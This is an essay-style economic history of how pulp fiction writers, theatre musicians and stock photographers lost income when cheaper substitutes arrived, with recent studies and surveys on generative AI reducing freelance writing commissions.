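Some of the sales figures from this period are badly inflated. One widely copied claim is that Gil Brewer's Gold Medal novel *13 French Street* sold more than 12 million copies. In a comment on Gorman's *Gold Medal sales figures. Can these be right?* (2011), the crime novelist Bill Pronzini put the true figure at around 1.5 million, based on a file card kept by Brewer's agent. At a cent a copy, Brewer would have earned $15,000 rather than $120,000.

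### Comics and Hollywood

Comics publishers paid by the page. William Woolfolk, who wrote for several of them, kept notebooks of his sales, so he is one of the few writers whose monthly income we know. He earned $1,064 in January 1945, at $5 to $7 a page (O'Hearn, 2011, *Woolfolk Records 1945/01*), and $1,008 in June 1950, at $10 to $12.50 a page (O'Hearn, 2013, *Woolfolk records 1950/06*).

Woolfolk's rate had nearly doubled, but he had sold only about half as many pages. After inflation, he earned about a quarter less than in 1945. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and Woolfolk was unusually productive. Still, a writer who could earn $1,000 a month from comics in 1950 was making more than nearly all the pulp regulars of the 1930s, even after inflation.

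Getting into comics depended partly on knowing an editor. Edmond Hamilton wrote nearly all the novels in *Captain Future*, a science fiction pulp that closed during the wartime paper shortage. Mort Weisinger, the editor who had the idea for the magazine, moved to the comics publisher DC in 1941 and took many of his pulp writers with him, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hamilton, Edmond* records. Hamilton wrote occasional scripts during the war and became one of DC's regular writers at the end of 1946. He was still writing for both comics and pulps in 1951, according to Thomas in *Edmond Hamilton Comics*. He wrote many of the Superman and Batman stories before he retired from comics in 1966, by Comic Vine's account. The move gave him about twenty years of regular work, though his earnings are unknown.

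Gardner Fox is a less typical case than he looks, because he worked in several media at once more than he moved from one to another. He was a lawyer who took up comics at the end of the Depression to add to his income, and he wrote more than 4,000 scripts. He also wrote for the pulps and published at least one novel in almost every year from 1944 to 1982, according to Tellers of Weird Tales (2013). Even he had little security. DC dropped him and other veteran writers after they asked for health insurance, according to *The Gardner Francis Fox Library* (Rip Jagger, 2020), a fan's blog post that gives no source.

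Hollywood paid more than comics but hired far fewer people. Gruber had tried for years to sell a mystery to Hollywood. In 1942 a producer offered $1,000 for one of his westerns, and Gruber's agent got him six weeks of scriptwriting at $350 a week. That was no more than the $1,500 to $2,000 a month he was already earning, but he had been writing 800,000 words a year to earn it, and the work was wearing him out. He planned to return to New York after six weeks but did not see the city again until 1946, and he went on writing for film and television long after that.

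In 1945 he finally sold his first mystery, *The French Key*, to a film company for $14,000. At a cent a word, he would have had to write 1.4 million words to earn that much. By 1967 he had written 65 screenplays and about 100 television scripts, created three television series and sold 25 books to the movies. After 1941 he wrote only five or six stories shorter than a novel.

Steve Fisher's film money also came early. In 1941 he got a six-month studio contract and sold his novel *I Wake Up Screaming* to Twentieth Century-Fox for $7,500. By 1950 studios were buying less published fiction. The agent Jules Goldstone complained about this to Variety (1950), although he had just sold a short story to RKO for $20,000. Sales like that gave writers a reason to keep trying, but very few could have relied on one for a year's income.

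### Two writers who stayed with the pulps

Walter Gibson had already lost most of his Shadow work when his editor telephoned in 1949. Murania Press' *Birthday Boy* recounts that he wrote 24 novels of about 60,000 words each under his first yearly contract, in 1932, for a total of about 1.44 million words. In 1943 Street & Smith cut the magazine to one issue a month and shortened the novels to 30,000 words, or 45,000 according to Severin and Holt's *The Shadow*. By either figure, he was writing at least 60 percent fewer words for the magazine.

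In 1946 he argued with Street & Smith over his contract, and the firm told him by letter that it had found a new writer. It took him back in 1948 for the last five issues, so the phone call ended a revival of about a year. He also lost his work writing *Shadow Comics*, because Street & Smith closed its comics at the same time as its pulps.

The Shadow had been Gibson's main source of income for fifteen years, according to *From The Shadow into Light* (DeBonis, 2021), an admiring article that draws on a biography of him. His second wife divorced him in December 1948, and he fell into a depression that DeBonis attributes to both the divorce and his shrinking income. He lived in his son's apartment for three months, then toured with the magician Harry Blackstone, selling souvenir magic books at the shows. He later sued Street & Smith for $40,000 in royalties.

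He never stopped writing for long. He wrote comics and true crime in the 1950s, edited *Mystery Digest* in 1957 and wrote five adventure novels for young readers in the early 1960s. In 1963 he published a new Shadow novel in paperback. Although he had been one of the most productive writers in the business, he needed several kinds of work to replace one steady buyer.

J. Edward Leithead was a more ordinary pulp professional. He sold more than 200 stories, mostly westerns, from 1922 to 1950, and survived the bankruptcy of his main publisher in the 1930s. For seven years from about 1940, he sold 24 stories a year to two of A. A. Wyn's magazines. He stayed with the pulps when Gruber left for California. In *J. Edward Leithead* (1967), a memoir for a western history magazine, he recalled that Gruber took him to lunch before leaving.

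Leithead had one useful connection, the editor Donald Wollheim, whom he knew from Wyn's office. Wollheim moved to Avon and then to Ace, and reprinted several of Leithead's old serials as paperbacks. Avon also paid Leithead for a novel to launch a Wild Bill Hickok magazine, then decided the market was too poor to start it. He sold his last western in 1950, and afterwards wrote articles for a fan magazine about dime novels, the cheap fiction of his boyhood.

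As a young man he had watched movies replace the dime novels, but he admitted he hadn't wanted to believe the same thing was happening to the pulps. He blamed television, although fewer than one home in ten had a set when he made his last sale.

### The science fiction boom and bust

Science fiction writers had a later and sharper shock. Science fiction magazines multiplied while the other pulps were closing. There had never been more than eight or nine at once before the 1950s, but by 1953 there were nearly forty, according to Robert Silverberg's *Science Fiction in the Fifties*. Andrew Fox's *Who Killed Science Fiction?* gives more than sixty. Silverberg, who began selling in the mid-1950s, recalled that established writers could sell everything they wrote.

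The best magazines paid three to five cents a word, and even the worst rarely paid less than one. James Gunn got $150 for a 12,000-word story in *Planet Stories*, or one and a quarter cents a word, according to the Kenneth Spencer Research Library's *Remembering James E. Gunn and His Alternate Worlds* (2021). Malzberg estimated that a family could just about live on $5,000 a year and that a professional could earn $500 a month by writing about a thousand words a day.

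Malzberg thought that even in the boom only twenty, or perhaps forty, science fiction writers earned as much as an accountant, out of two or three hundred with some professional standing. His other figures make this plausible. He estimated that the magazines bought nearly 3,000 stories a year. If the average story was 6,000 words and earned a cent and a half a word, the magazines spent about $260,000 a year, enough to pay some fifty people $5,000 each. Part of that money went to occasional contributors, which left less for the full-time writers.

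The bust began before American News stopped distributing magazines in 1957. Ashley counts fourteen American science fiction magazines at the start of 1956, far fewer than the forty of 1953. Malzberg writes that twenty magazines closed in 1958 and that sales of the leading ones halved. Twenty closures are hard to reconcile with Ashley's count unless publishers had started many new titles in between. But the accounts agree that only about half a dozen magazines were left by 1960, and a writer with a rejected story had almost nowhere else to send it.

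Silverberg responded to the collapse by giving up science fiction for about five years, and Alfred Bester put most of his effort into other work. Algis Budrys, whom Malzberg thought possibly the best of his generation, published one minor novel and a few stories between 1959 and 1978. Andrew Fox says that Isaac Asimov also turned to other work after the closures, but Malzberg says Asimov cut back early in the decade, when the magazines were still buying freely. The collapse can't have been why he left, though it probably gave him another reason to stay away.

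Books replaced some of the lost income. Ace, Ballantine and Doubleday were still buying science fiction in 1959. But magazines had also paid for work that later appeared in books. Gunn taught his students to "sell it twice", first to a magazine and then as part of a book, and most of the important novels of the 1950s had appeared in magazines first. When a magazine closed, an author lost the first of those two payments.

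Book publishers didn't always pay, either. Gnome Press published Asimov's *I, Robot* and his Foundation books, but he said it never paid him royalties. According to Kirkus Reviews, he eventually recovered the rights and took the books to Doubleday. Authors who could recover the rights to their old work had something to sell when magazines stopped buying new stories.

The closest thing to a survey of the damage came in 1960, when a fan named Earl Kemp sent five questions to 108 writers, editors, publishers and fans. Of the 71 who replied, most did not expect the magazines to recover, and they disagreed about whether paperback originals would save the field. Kemp did not ask what anyone earned. His first question, whether magazine science fiction was dead, also invited gloomy answers, and several leading magazines were still publishing. By 1965 science fiction was booming again, this time largely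 in paperback, which helped the writers who had kept going or could afford to come back.

### Who lost most

Writers who specialized in short stories probably lost the most, because the growing book market had little demand for short stories. Gruber said he would rather write 24 short stories than one novel, even though the stories, at 5,000 words each, would have been twice as long in total as a short novel. He was never more than a few hours from finishing a story, whereas a novel took weeks. Novels were also riskier. If an editor rejected a short story, the writer lost a few days' work and could try another magazine, but with an unsold novel he could lose a month's work or more.

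Some short-story writers found other magazines to write for. Thomas reports in *The Day the Music Died…* that Paul Ernst and Hugh B. Cave moved to women's magazines and that others wrote for men's magazines. Editors of men's adventure magazines often wanted stories they could present as true, so these magazines only partly replaced the fiction pulps. Thomas adds that Victor Rousseau disappeared from print, but Rousseau was about seventy in 1949 and may just have retired.

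The slicks had offered slow writers a better chance. In the early 1930s one sale to *Cosmopolitan* could pay as much as fifty pulp stories, so a writer could spend two months on a story and still earn a good living. The western writer Luke Short moved from the pulps to *The Saturday Evening Post*, but later writers had fewer slicks to sell to. *Collier's* closed in 1957 and the *Post* in 1969, and many of the surviving slicks published less fiction. This removed the best-paid work for people who wrote short stories well but slowly. The paperback houses were a poor alternative for them, since at Whittington's rate of $1,000 a novel, an author who needed six months for each book would have earned $2,000 a year.

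Beginners lost a place to learn while being paid. The amateurs' tenth of the pulp market came to about 3,900 sales a year, if their stories averaged 5,000 words. Few of these sales paid much, but they taught newcomers what editors wanted. In science fiction, for example, getting started later became much harder. In 1955, by Malzberg's estimates, two or three hundred writers shared nearly 3,000 sales a year, or about ten each. By around 1980, more than a thousand writers were competing for about 300.

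Nobody counted the writers, but we can roughly compare how much fiction the old and new markets bought. Gold Medal published 66 titles in 1951. At 60,000 words each, they came to about 4 million words, or 2 percent of the 195 million that Gruber thought the pulps needed in 1934. Even ten publishers of that size would have bought only a fifth as much as the pulps. Comics, film and television employed other writers, but there is no good estimate of how many had come from the pulps.

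Most pulp regulars therefore very likely earned less from fiction after the magazines closed, though the best-known ones often earned more. They were not necessarily poorer overall, since most had earned modestly from the pulps and many could find other jobs in the prosperous 1950s. Malzberg thought science fiction writers would have made more money for less effort in insurance or at a university. In the 1980s Whittington guessed that fewer than 500 Americans made a living from full-time freelance writing of any kind. If he was even roughly right, the country had fewer full-time freelancers than the pulps alone had supported in 1934.

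## Did other creative workers fare the same when cheaper substitutes arrived?

After the pulps closed, paperback and comics publishers still needed to buy stories. Cinema musicians fared worse because, after 1927, an orchestra could record a film's music once and thousands of cinemas could play the recording. Stock photographers, who sell ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists, are a more recent case. Economists have measured what happened to them when AI images went on sale alongside their own.

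### Theatre musicians and sound film

Silent films needed live music. A small cinema might hire a single pianist, while the grandest had an orchestra of 50 to 75. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American Federation of Musicians, reports that some 22,000 people played in theatre pits in 1926. They made up nearly a fifth of the union.

Warner Brothers released *Don Juan*, the first film with a synchronized score, in August 1926. By January 1929, 1,300 American cinemas had sound equipment, and two years later 13,128 out of about 22,000 had it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, *Monthly Labor Review* (1931), used a union levy to count the lost jobs. The number of theatre musicians who paid the levy fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 9,795 two years later. By 1934 about 4,100 had theatre work.

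The Depression began partway through these cuts, but it doesn't explain the first ones. Cinema attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York union's magazine, Allegro. The Depression did more damage from about 1931, when owners dropped the live variety acts that had kept orchestras employed in bigger theatres. The jobs didn't return when the economy recovered. In 1950, theatres of every kind, including opera houses, employed 4,085 musicians.

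A large cinema with fifteen musicians at $60 a week spent $46,800 a year on their wages. Sound equipment cost at most $15,000, so it paid for itself within about 17 weeks, leaving aside running costs.

Small cinemas had less to gain from replacing their musicians. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, describes a pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small theatre and had been out of work since October 1930. His wife took in sewing. If his employer paid $9,000 for sound equipment, the usual price for a cinema with about 1,000 seats, the savings on the pianist's wages would have taken more than four years to cover it. Such owners probably bought sound because audiences wanted talking films, and the pianist lost his job as a side effect.

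When the talkies arrived, musicians lost work mostly because recorded sound replaced them, as AI could replace writers. Some of the loss also came from audiences leaving silent films and variety theatres for the talkies, much as readers could switch to other entertainment.

Sound film created very little new work for the musicians it displaced. The studios needed only about 200 more musicians, at $500 a week. Hundreds of musicians went to Los Angeles hoping for these jobs, and many had to borrow money to get home. Radio supported another 500 to 600. Together, the studios and radio provided at most one new job for every twelve theatre jobs lost by 1931.

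Other trades did better than cinema musicians when sound film arrived. Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write the songs for one film. The big cinema chains said that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had eliminated for musicians. The Monthly Labor Review had no figures to test this, but it found that the new projectionists were not former cinema musicians.

Theatre owners were the first to benefit from the lower wage bill. Musicians' pay fell from almost $1 million a week in 1929 to less than $700,000 a week in 1930. Some of the savings went to equipment makers and film studios, but nobody seems to have worked out how much.

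### The union's campaign and the recording ban

The musicians had a strong union that won some early concessions. In 1927, two strikes in St. Louis won cinema musicians seven weeks of full pay, during which they did not play. Deals like this delayed the layoffs but did not prevent them.

Several branches wanted members to refuse to record for films. Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought the studios would offer yearly salaries to the few players they needed, who would then leave the union. He tried instead to win over the public, with union advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time's *Weber v. Robots* described one that showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog. More than three million people sent in coupons opposing the removal of live music from theatres, though signing was free and did not commit them to avoid the talkies. The campaign cost nearly $1 million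 over two years, and Leiter thinks it slowed the job losses a little.

James Petrillo, who succeeded Weber in 1940, preferred direct action. By then jukeboxes and radio stations were also replacing live players with records, and Petrillo argued that musicians were destroying their own jobs by recording. From 1 August 1942 he barred union members from recording for record companies.

The companies held out for a long time because they had stockpiled recordings, they could still record singers without a band, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. The public was on their side, with 73 percent in a Gallup poll wanting the government to take legal action against Petrillo. President Roosevelt asked him to end the ban in October 1944, and he refused. The companies gave in because they were competing with each other. Decca had settled in September 1943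 and was recording nearly all the new songs. Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944, when they were in danger of losing their stars to Decca.

Under the settlement, the companies paid a fee on each new record into a fund that the union controlled. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a two-dollar one. The fund hired musicians to perform live, so the money could go to people who had never made a record.

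The fund was a victory for the union, but a small one compared with what theatre musicians had lost. Americans bought about 275 million records in 1946. If every record had earned the fund a cent, it would have received $2.75 million, or about three weeks of the theatres' 1929 payroll. The fund also came more than a decade after most of the theatre jobs had gone, and the union had to give up trying to keep records off the radio.

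The ban worked because record companies needed new performances, and the union controlled nearly everyone who could give them. Frank Gruber had no such power when pulp publishers refused him a higher rate. Fiction writers would find it even harder to strike against a publisher that used a large language model, because the model doesn't need a new human-written story for each one it produces.

### Stock photographers and AI images

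Photographers faced cheap competition well before AI. In the 2000s, online picture libraries began selling amateurs' work for far less than the established agencies charged. Many of these amateurs had other jobs and were happy with a small payment.

Prices were therefore already low when AI images arrived. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace where buyers subscribe for a set number of pictures and the artist gets 33 percent of the price. On a plan offering ten pictures for $30 a month, the artist earns about a dollar a picture.

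In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The marketplace still banned AI images of real brands, mainly over copyright, which gave the economists a comparison group. They used a method called difference-in-differences, measuring the change in about 1,450 subjects open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", and subtracting the change in 395 brand subjects, such as Starbucks. For example, if monthly uploads rose from 40 to 60 in an open subject and from 40 to 45 in a brand subject, the estimated effect of AI would be 15 of the 20 extra pictures.

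The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They had moved together before the announcement, which supports this assumption. But an artist could work in both groups, so AI may have affected the brand subjects too.

The economists also built a model to show why the outcome wasn't obvious. In the model, sellers enter the market if they expect to cover their costs, and buyers search if they expect to find something they like. A larger choice attracts more buyers. A buyer's liking for a picture is a random number, and she buys the picture if the number is above zero. If her liking for human-made pictures is spread evenly between −3 and 1, she buys a quarter of those she looks at. If she likes AI pictures one point more, the range becomes −2 to 2 and she buys half.

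If AI pictures are cheap to make but bad, they clutter the search results, buyers leave and the market shrinks. If they are cheap and somewhat better than human-made ones, more buyers come, but so many sellers arrive that each picture is less likely to sell. If they are much better, the remaining sellers sell more easily, but human-made pictures probably disappear.

The results fit the middle case. The table lists the effects from this paper and newer estimates for the same marketplace from *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a talk by Goldberg (2026).

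| Effect of admitting AI images | Goldberg and Lam | Goldberg |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Stanford's summary of the first study, gives smaller increases of 78 percent for images and 39 percent for sales. The study's introduction gives the same figures, but they are logarithmic coefficients, which convert to increases of 119 and 48 percent.

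The fall in sales of human-made pictures is the most reliable of these results. The economists could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that it sold in its first month. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated growth in total sales dropped from 48 to 13 percent, but the estimated fall in sales of human-made pictures changed only from 32 to 34 percent. Since the marketplace didn't change its prices, the artists' income from those pictures probably fell by about as much.

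The loss may have fallen mainly on the artists who left. In the newer estimates, sales of human-made pictures and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so the artists who stayed sold about as much as before on average. The older estimates imply that those who stayed sold about 12 percent less on average. Some of the artists who seem to have left may have taken up AI, but the published figures don't show how many.

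Artists began uploading less before they had any AI competition on the site. In the six months after the announcement, uploads of human-made pictures fell by 14 percent. Street & Smith had likewise decided to leave the pulps while the magazines were still selling well.

Some kinds of work held up better. Output of human-made pictures fell by 17 percent in subjects that mostly show people and 23 percent in the others. The marketplace requires a signed release for any recognizable person, which is awkward to provide for an AI-generated face. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a similar divide on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent AI image generator launched, illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted much less, but comic artists were less affected because a comic has to keep the same style from one picture to the next. These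 results track posts rather than income, so they are only indirect evidence about earnings.

It is less clear whether specializing helps. Goldberg and Lam warn that small niche subjects are particularly at risk. Output of human-made pictures fell less in those subjects than in larger ones, by 13 percent compared with 25 percent, but each human-made picture's chance of selling fell further. The newer study finds that artists working without AI have been moving into niches, while AI pictures cluster together. This suggests that the greater variety found in the first paper, an increase of about 6 percent on its main measure, is less valuable to buyers than it first appeared.

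Most of the harm to photographers on this marketplace came from dilution. Before the change, about 24 percent of new pictures in the open subjects sold, and AI lowered that rate by roughly five percentage points. Buyers had more pictures to choose from, but prices did not fall. Sales rose, and the marketplace still took its two-thirds share, while people selling AI pictures received most of the rest of the increase. The study's figures can't include customers who stopped buying stock pictures and generated their own. Losing those customers is the equivalent of writer replacement, so photographers' total loss may be larger.

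### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases the wider market grew while the people who used to supply it lost work. Cinema audiences grew as cinemas dismissed their orchestras, the picture marketplace sold more pictures, and paperbacks and comics boomed as the pulps closed. So rising book sales would be weak evidence that novelists' incomes are safe.

The cases differ most in how much work the substitutes still provided for the same people. A publisher of paperback originals had to buy a new novel for every title, so pulp writers who could write novels could sell to paperback publishers instead. A film studio needed only one orchestra to record the music for thousands of cinemas. Photographers can sell AI pictures, but so can people with no experience in photography.

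The pulp writers also had more time to adapt. Their market took more than ten years to disappear after 1944, and Gruber had left for Hollywood before the decline began. Theatre musicians lost half their jobs in two years, and the picture marketplace changed within months. Even a writer willing to retrain would struggle to keep up with a change that fast.

The cinema musicians are the closest precedent for a machine that replaces writers, but they are a better guide to routine commercial writing than to novels. People went to the cinema for the film, so an owner could dismiss his pianist without losing his audience. A company that orders product descriptions or routine articles is in much the same position. A novelist's readers pay for the writing itself, and often for a particular author, so a publisher who replaced her would take a bigger risk.

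## Has generative AI reduced paid commissions for freelance writers?

Clients have cut back on routine commercial writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Generative AI is very likely the main reason. It is harder to tell whether clients have also cut back on fiction, because few studies count fiction separately.

### The first studies

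Most of the evidence comes from online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post jobs and freelancers around the world bid for them. Many of these jobs last only a few weeks, so changes in demand show up quickly. Economists soon began measuring ChatGPT's effect with the same difference-in-differences method used in the study of stock photographs.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers and found that, after ChatGPT's release, those in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, lost about 2 percent of their contracts and 5 percent of their monthly earnings compared with freelancers in less exposed occupations. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on how AI affects freelancers' skills, notes that top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have lost more.

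Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts instead. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could largely do had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work, as Hasan (2026) reports in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Posts may have fallen much more than contracts per freelancer partly because freelancers who couldn't find one kind of job could bid for another.

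The most detailed early study, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), sorted more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of work. It classed 12 of these, mostly writing and translation, as replaceable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could produce work of similar quality. It classed another 45, including most graphic design, as largely beyond the ChatGPT of 2022.

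After ChatGPT's release, posts for the unaffected work rose by 17 percent. Posts for replaceable work ended up 24 percent below where the same growth would have put them. If each group had started with 100 posts a week, the unaffected group would have risen to 117 and the replaceable group would have fallen to 89, a drop of 11 percent. The paper reports a drop of 7 percent because it adds the two percentage changes instead of compounding them.

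The losses varied by type of writing. Posts for "about us" pages fell by 59 percent against the trend, property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52 percent, and blog writing by 20 percent. Posts for fiction writing did not fall significantly. Nearly all the decline was in jobs of three weeks or less. Because there were fewer jobs and about as many applicants, the number of applicants per job was about 22 percent higher than the trend implied.

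### The OpenAI and Upwork report

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to the middle of 2026. It compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients hire freelancers to do on Upwork. Three of its six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Its bleak figures for writing are more convincing because both companies would benefit from showing that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers, and because the report emphasizes new kinds of project.

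Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Content writing's share of all posts then fell by nearly a third, from about 1.84 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.27 percent a year later. The category covers blogs, articles, scripts and creative writing, so it probably includes some commissions for fiction.

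The report uses a measure called AI intensity to test whether freelancers lost work in the activities people use ChatGPT for. AI intensity is an activity's share of ChatGPT conversations in the second half of 2025 divided by its share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023. An activity with 12 percent of the conversations and 4 percent of the posts would have an intensity of 3. Content writing scored about 3 on a similar calculation.

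If clients were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with an intensity above 1 would lose share on Upwork and the others would gain it. This happened in 43 of 63 categories, compared with roughly half expected by chance. Of the other 20, six had a high intensity but gained share, and 14 had a low intensity but lost it.

The report's later figures suggest why some categories don't fit. Web development accounted for less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations, yet its share of Upwork posts fell by two percentage points in the year to mid-2026. The ChatGPT sample covers only individual consumer accounts, so web developers may have lost work to separate AI coding tools bought by companies, which the sample would miss. Customer service may be an exception in the other direction. It was common in ChatGPT conversations, but its share of posts rose slightly, perhaps because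 companies still wanted a person to deal with customers.

The measure also makes replacement harder to detect. If a category happened to have unusually few posts in early 2023, its intensity would look high, and its share would then rise as posts returned to normal. It would count as an exception even if AI had taken some of its work.

According to the report, its comparison does not show that ChatGPT caused the changes. A category's share of posts can also fall without a fall in its number of posts, if other categories grow faster. For content writing, though, the report gives the fall in the number of posts, which agrees with the early studies.

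### What clients spent

Unlike job posts, payment records show whether clients stopped spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to track firms that were already paying freelance marketplaces in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half the firms that used them in the spring of 2022 were spending nothing on them three years later.

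Some of this decline would have happened without AI. Many firms hire a freelancer for only one project, so firms chosen because they were hiring in early 2022 were bound to hire less later. Spending at the firms that relied most on freelancers also fell between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The records cover design, coding and other work as well as writing.

Stevens found that for every dollar the firms most reliant on freelancers cut from their spending on freelance marketplaces, they spent about three cents more on AI services from OpenAI and Anthropic. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more, though that estimate is less reliable. A client may well think that a freelancer writes better and still decide that the difference isn't worth the 70 to 97 cents saved on each dollar.

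Clients can also use AI to bargain down freelancers' rates without replacing them. Hasan interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in 2025. One, who did marketing work, said that clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Only three of the 30 described this pressure on prices, so the interviews show how it works but not how common it is. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in clients' posted budgets as of 2023, so the pressure was not yet visible there.

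### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

ChatGPT's effect on writing commissions is hard to measure because of when it was released. Central banks had been raising interest rates for most of 2022, and many businesses that had hired freely during the pandemic were cutting back. Upwork job posts of all kinds fell between 2023 and 2025, so some of the fall in writing commissions probably had nothing to do with AI.

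A general slump doesn't explain the rest. On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, work that ChatGPT couldn't do was growing while writing and translation shrank, although the two groups had moved together before ChatGPT's release. The economists also ran their calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on 30 May 2022, when American interest rates were already rising, and found no effect.

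The losses among writers and translators were larger in work that language models could do well. Translation between Western European languages, which the models handled competently, fell by 23 percent, while translation into less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew held up better. A slump caused by higher interest rates could have hurt writers more than others if companies cut their marketing budgets first, but it would not explain this difference between languages. The estimates for individual kinds of work are imprecise, but the largest falls were in the short, formulaic texts that a chatbot writes most easily.

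AI may have cut some commissions by drawing readers away from clients' websites rather than by replacing writers. If a search engine answers a question with its own AI summary, fewer people visit company blogs, and companies have less reason to pay for new posts. A count of job listings can't distinguish between these two causes.

The wider economy is a stronger explanation for the loss of staff jobs than for the loss of freelance work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports falls of 20 to 50 percent in freelance demand for skills such as writing and translation, but effects of less than 1 percent on employment in Denmark. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied 9.4 million American job advertisements and found employers moving away from AI-exposed jobs from late 2023. It also cites researchers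 who blame the wider economy for the fall in entry-level hiring. Freelancers were always likely to lose work first, because a client can drop them by not ordering the next piece.

### What writers report

Several surveys have asked writers and other creative workers about their income. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a survey of British novelists by Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge. *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) analyzes a survey of 1,481 working writers that the agency Gotham Ghostwriters paid for. *Copywriter Survey 2026* (ProCopywriters, 2026) covers British copywriters. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (The Decoder) reports on the Freelance League of Japan's survey of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers.

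| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collett | 258 published UK novelists | February to May 2025 | 39% say AI has already hit their income; 85% expect it to lower their future income |
| Gotham Ghostwriters | 806 of the 1,481: freelancers and small-agency staff | August and September 2025 | Demand: 45% lower, 6% higher. Income: 40% lower, 7% higher |
| ProCopywriters | 573 UK copywriters | February 2026 | Median freelance day rate of £440, up 10% in two years |
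| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 online responses | October | 9.3% lost 10 to 50% of their income to AI; 2.7% lost more than half |

The low Japanese figure counts only people who lost at least a tenth of their income in one year, so others may have had smaller losses. Gotham's respondents could report a loss of any size. The Japanese figure also covers many people who draw rather than write.

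People chose whether to answer all these surveys, so the results can't measure the share of writers who have lost income. Writers angry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Gotham recruited through newsletters and professional bodies, including the American Society of Journalists and Authors (ASJA). More than 100 ASJA members took part, according to the society's *AI is Affecting Independent Writers' Work for Worse*. Gotham's respondents were mostly established, and the writing professionals among them, a group that excludes fiction authors, had a median income of $91,200.

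Surveys like these can also understate the damage. Gotham excluded anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week, which would leave out a freelancer who had lost most of her clients. Writers who have quit are unlikely to answer a professional body's survey, just as the pulp writers who took office jobs seldom left memoirs.

Gotham also asked a leading question, "How has AI changed demand for your work as a writing professional?" Freelancers who lose a client often have to guess why, and this wording suggests that AI is the reason. Gotham's report has a heading stating that "most" freelancers reported reduced demand and income, although fewer than half reported either one.

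Comparisons within a survey are somewhat more reliable. Bernoff emphasizes that the heaviest AI users did better than other freelancers, but more of them said AI had lowered their income (31 percent) than raised it (25 percent). Heavy users were also more likely to be content marketers, so their higher earnings may be due as much to their line of work as to AI. Gotham is repeating the survey in 2026. If similar people respond, a change between the two surveys would be more informative than either result alone.

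The copywriters' rising day rate doesn't necessarily contradict the other surveys, because a freelancer's income also depends on how many days she sells. In the same survey, freelancers had a median income of £33,000, which someone charging £440 a day would earn in 75 days. The two medians describe different people, and some of them work part-time by choice, but few can be selling close to a full year of work. The median rate would also rise if the cheapest work disappeared and the people who did it left the trade. ProCopywriters says that clients are paying more for strategy, which fits this explanation.

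ProCopywriters found that only 5 percent of copywriters with staff jobs were thinking of going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier years. This suggests that copywriters don't think freelancing is doing well.

### The work that pays for novels

Losses in commercial writing matter for fiction because few novelists live on their novels. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. Collett said most authors rely on other work, such as copywriting and translation, and that this work is "rapidly drying up". The 39 percent of novelists who reported a loss counted this work as well as their books, so the figure doesn't show how many have lost book sales to AI.

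Other work, such as editing, teaching, copywriting and journalism, appears to add substantially to American authors' incomes. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) cites a survey by the Authors Guild, the main American authors' organization, in which the median income was $2,000 from books alone and $5,000 with such work included. The paper's own survey of 137 fiction writers found a median income of $1,500 from fiction.

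Suppose a novelist earns $2,000 from her books, $2,000 from copywriting and $1,000 from teaching. If her copywriting clients give half their work to a chatbot, she loses $1,000, or a fifth of her income, even if her book sales stay the same. She then has to find other paid work, which may leave her less time to write fiction.

Frank Gruber depended on work for trade journals and Sunday school papers before he broke into the pulps. A beginner today might write blog posts and product descriptions, which are among the jobs clients have cut most.

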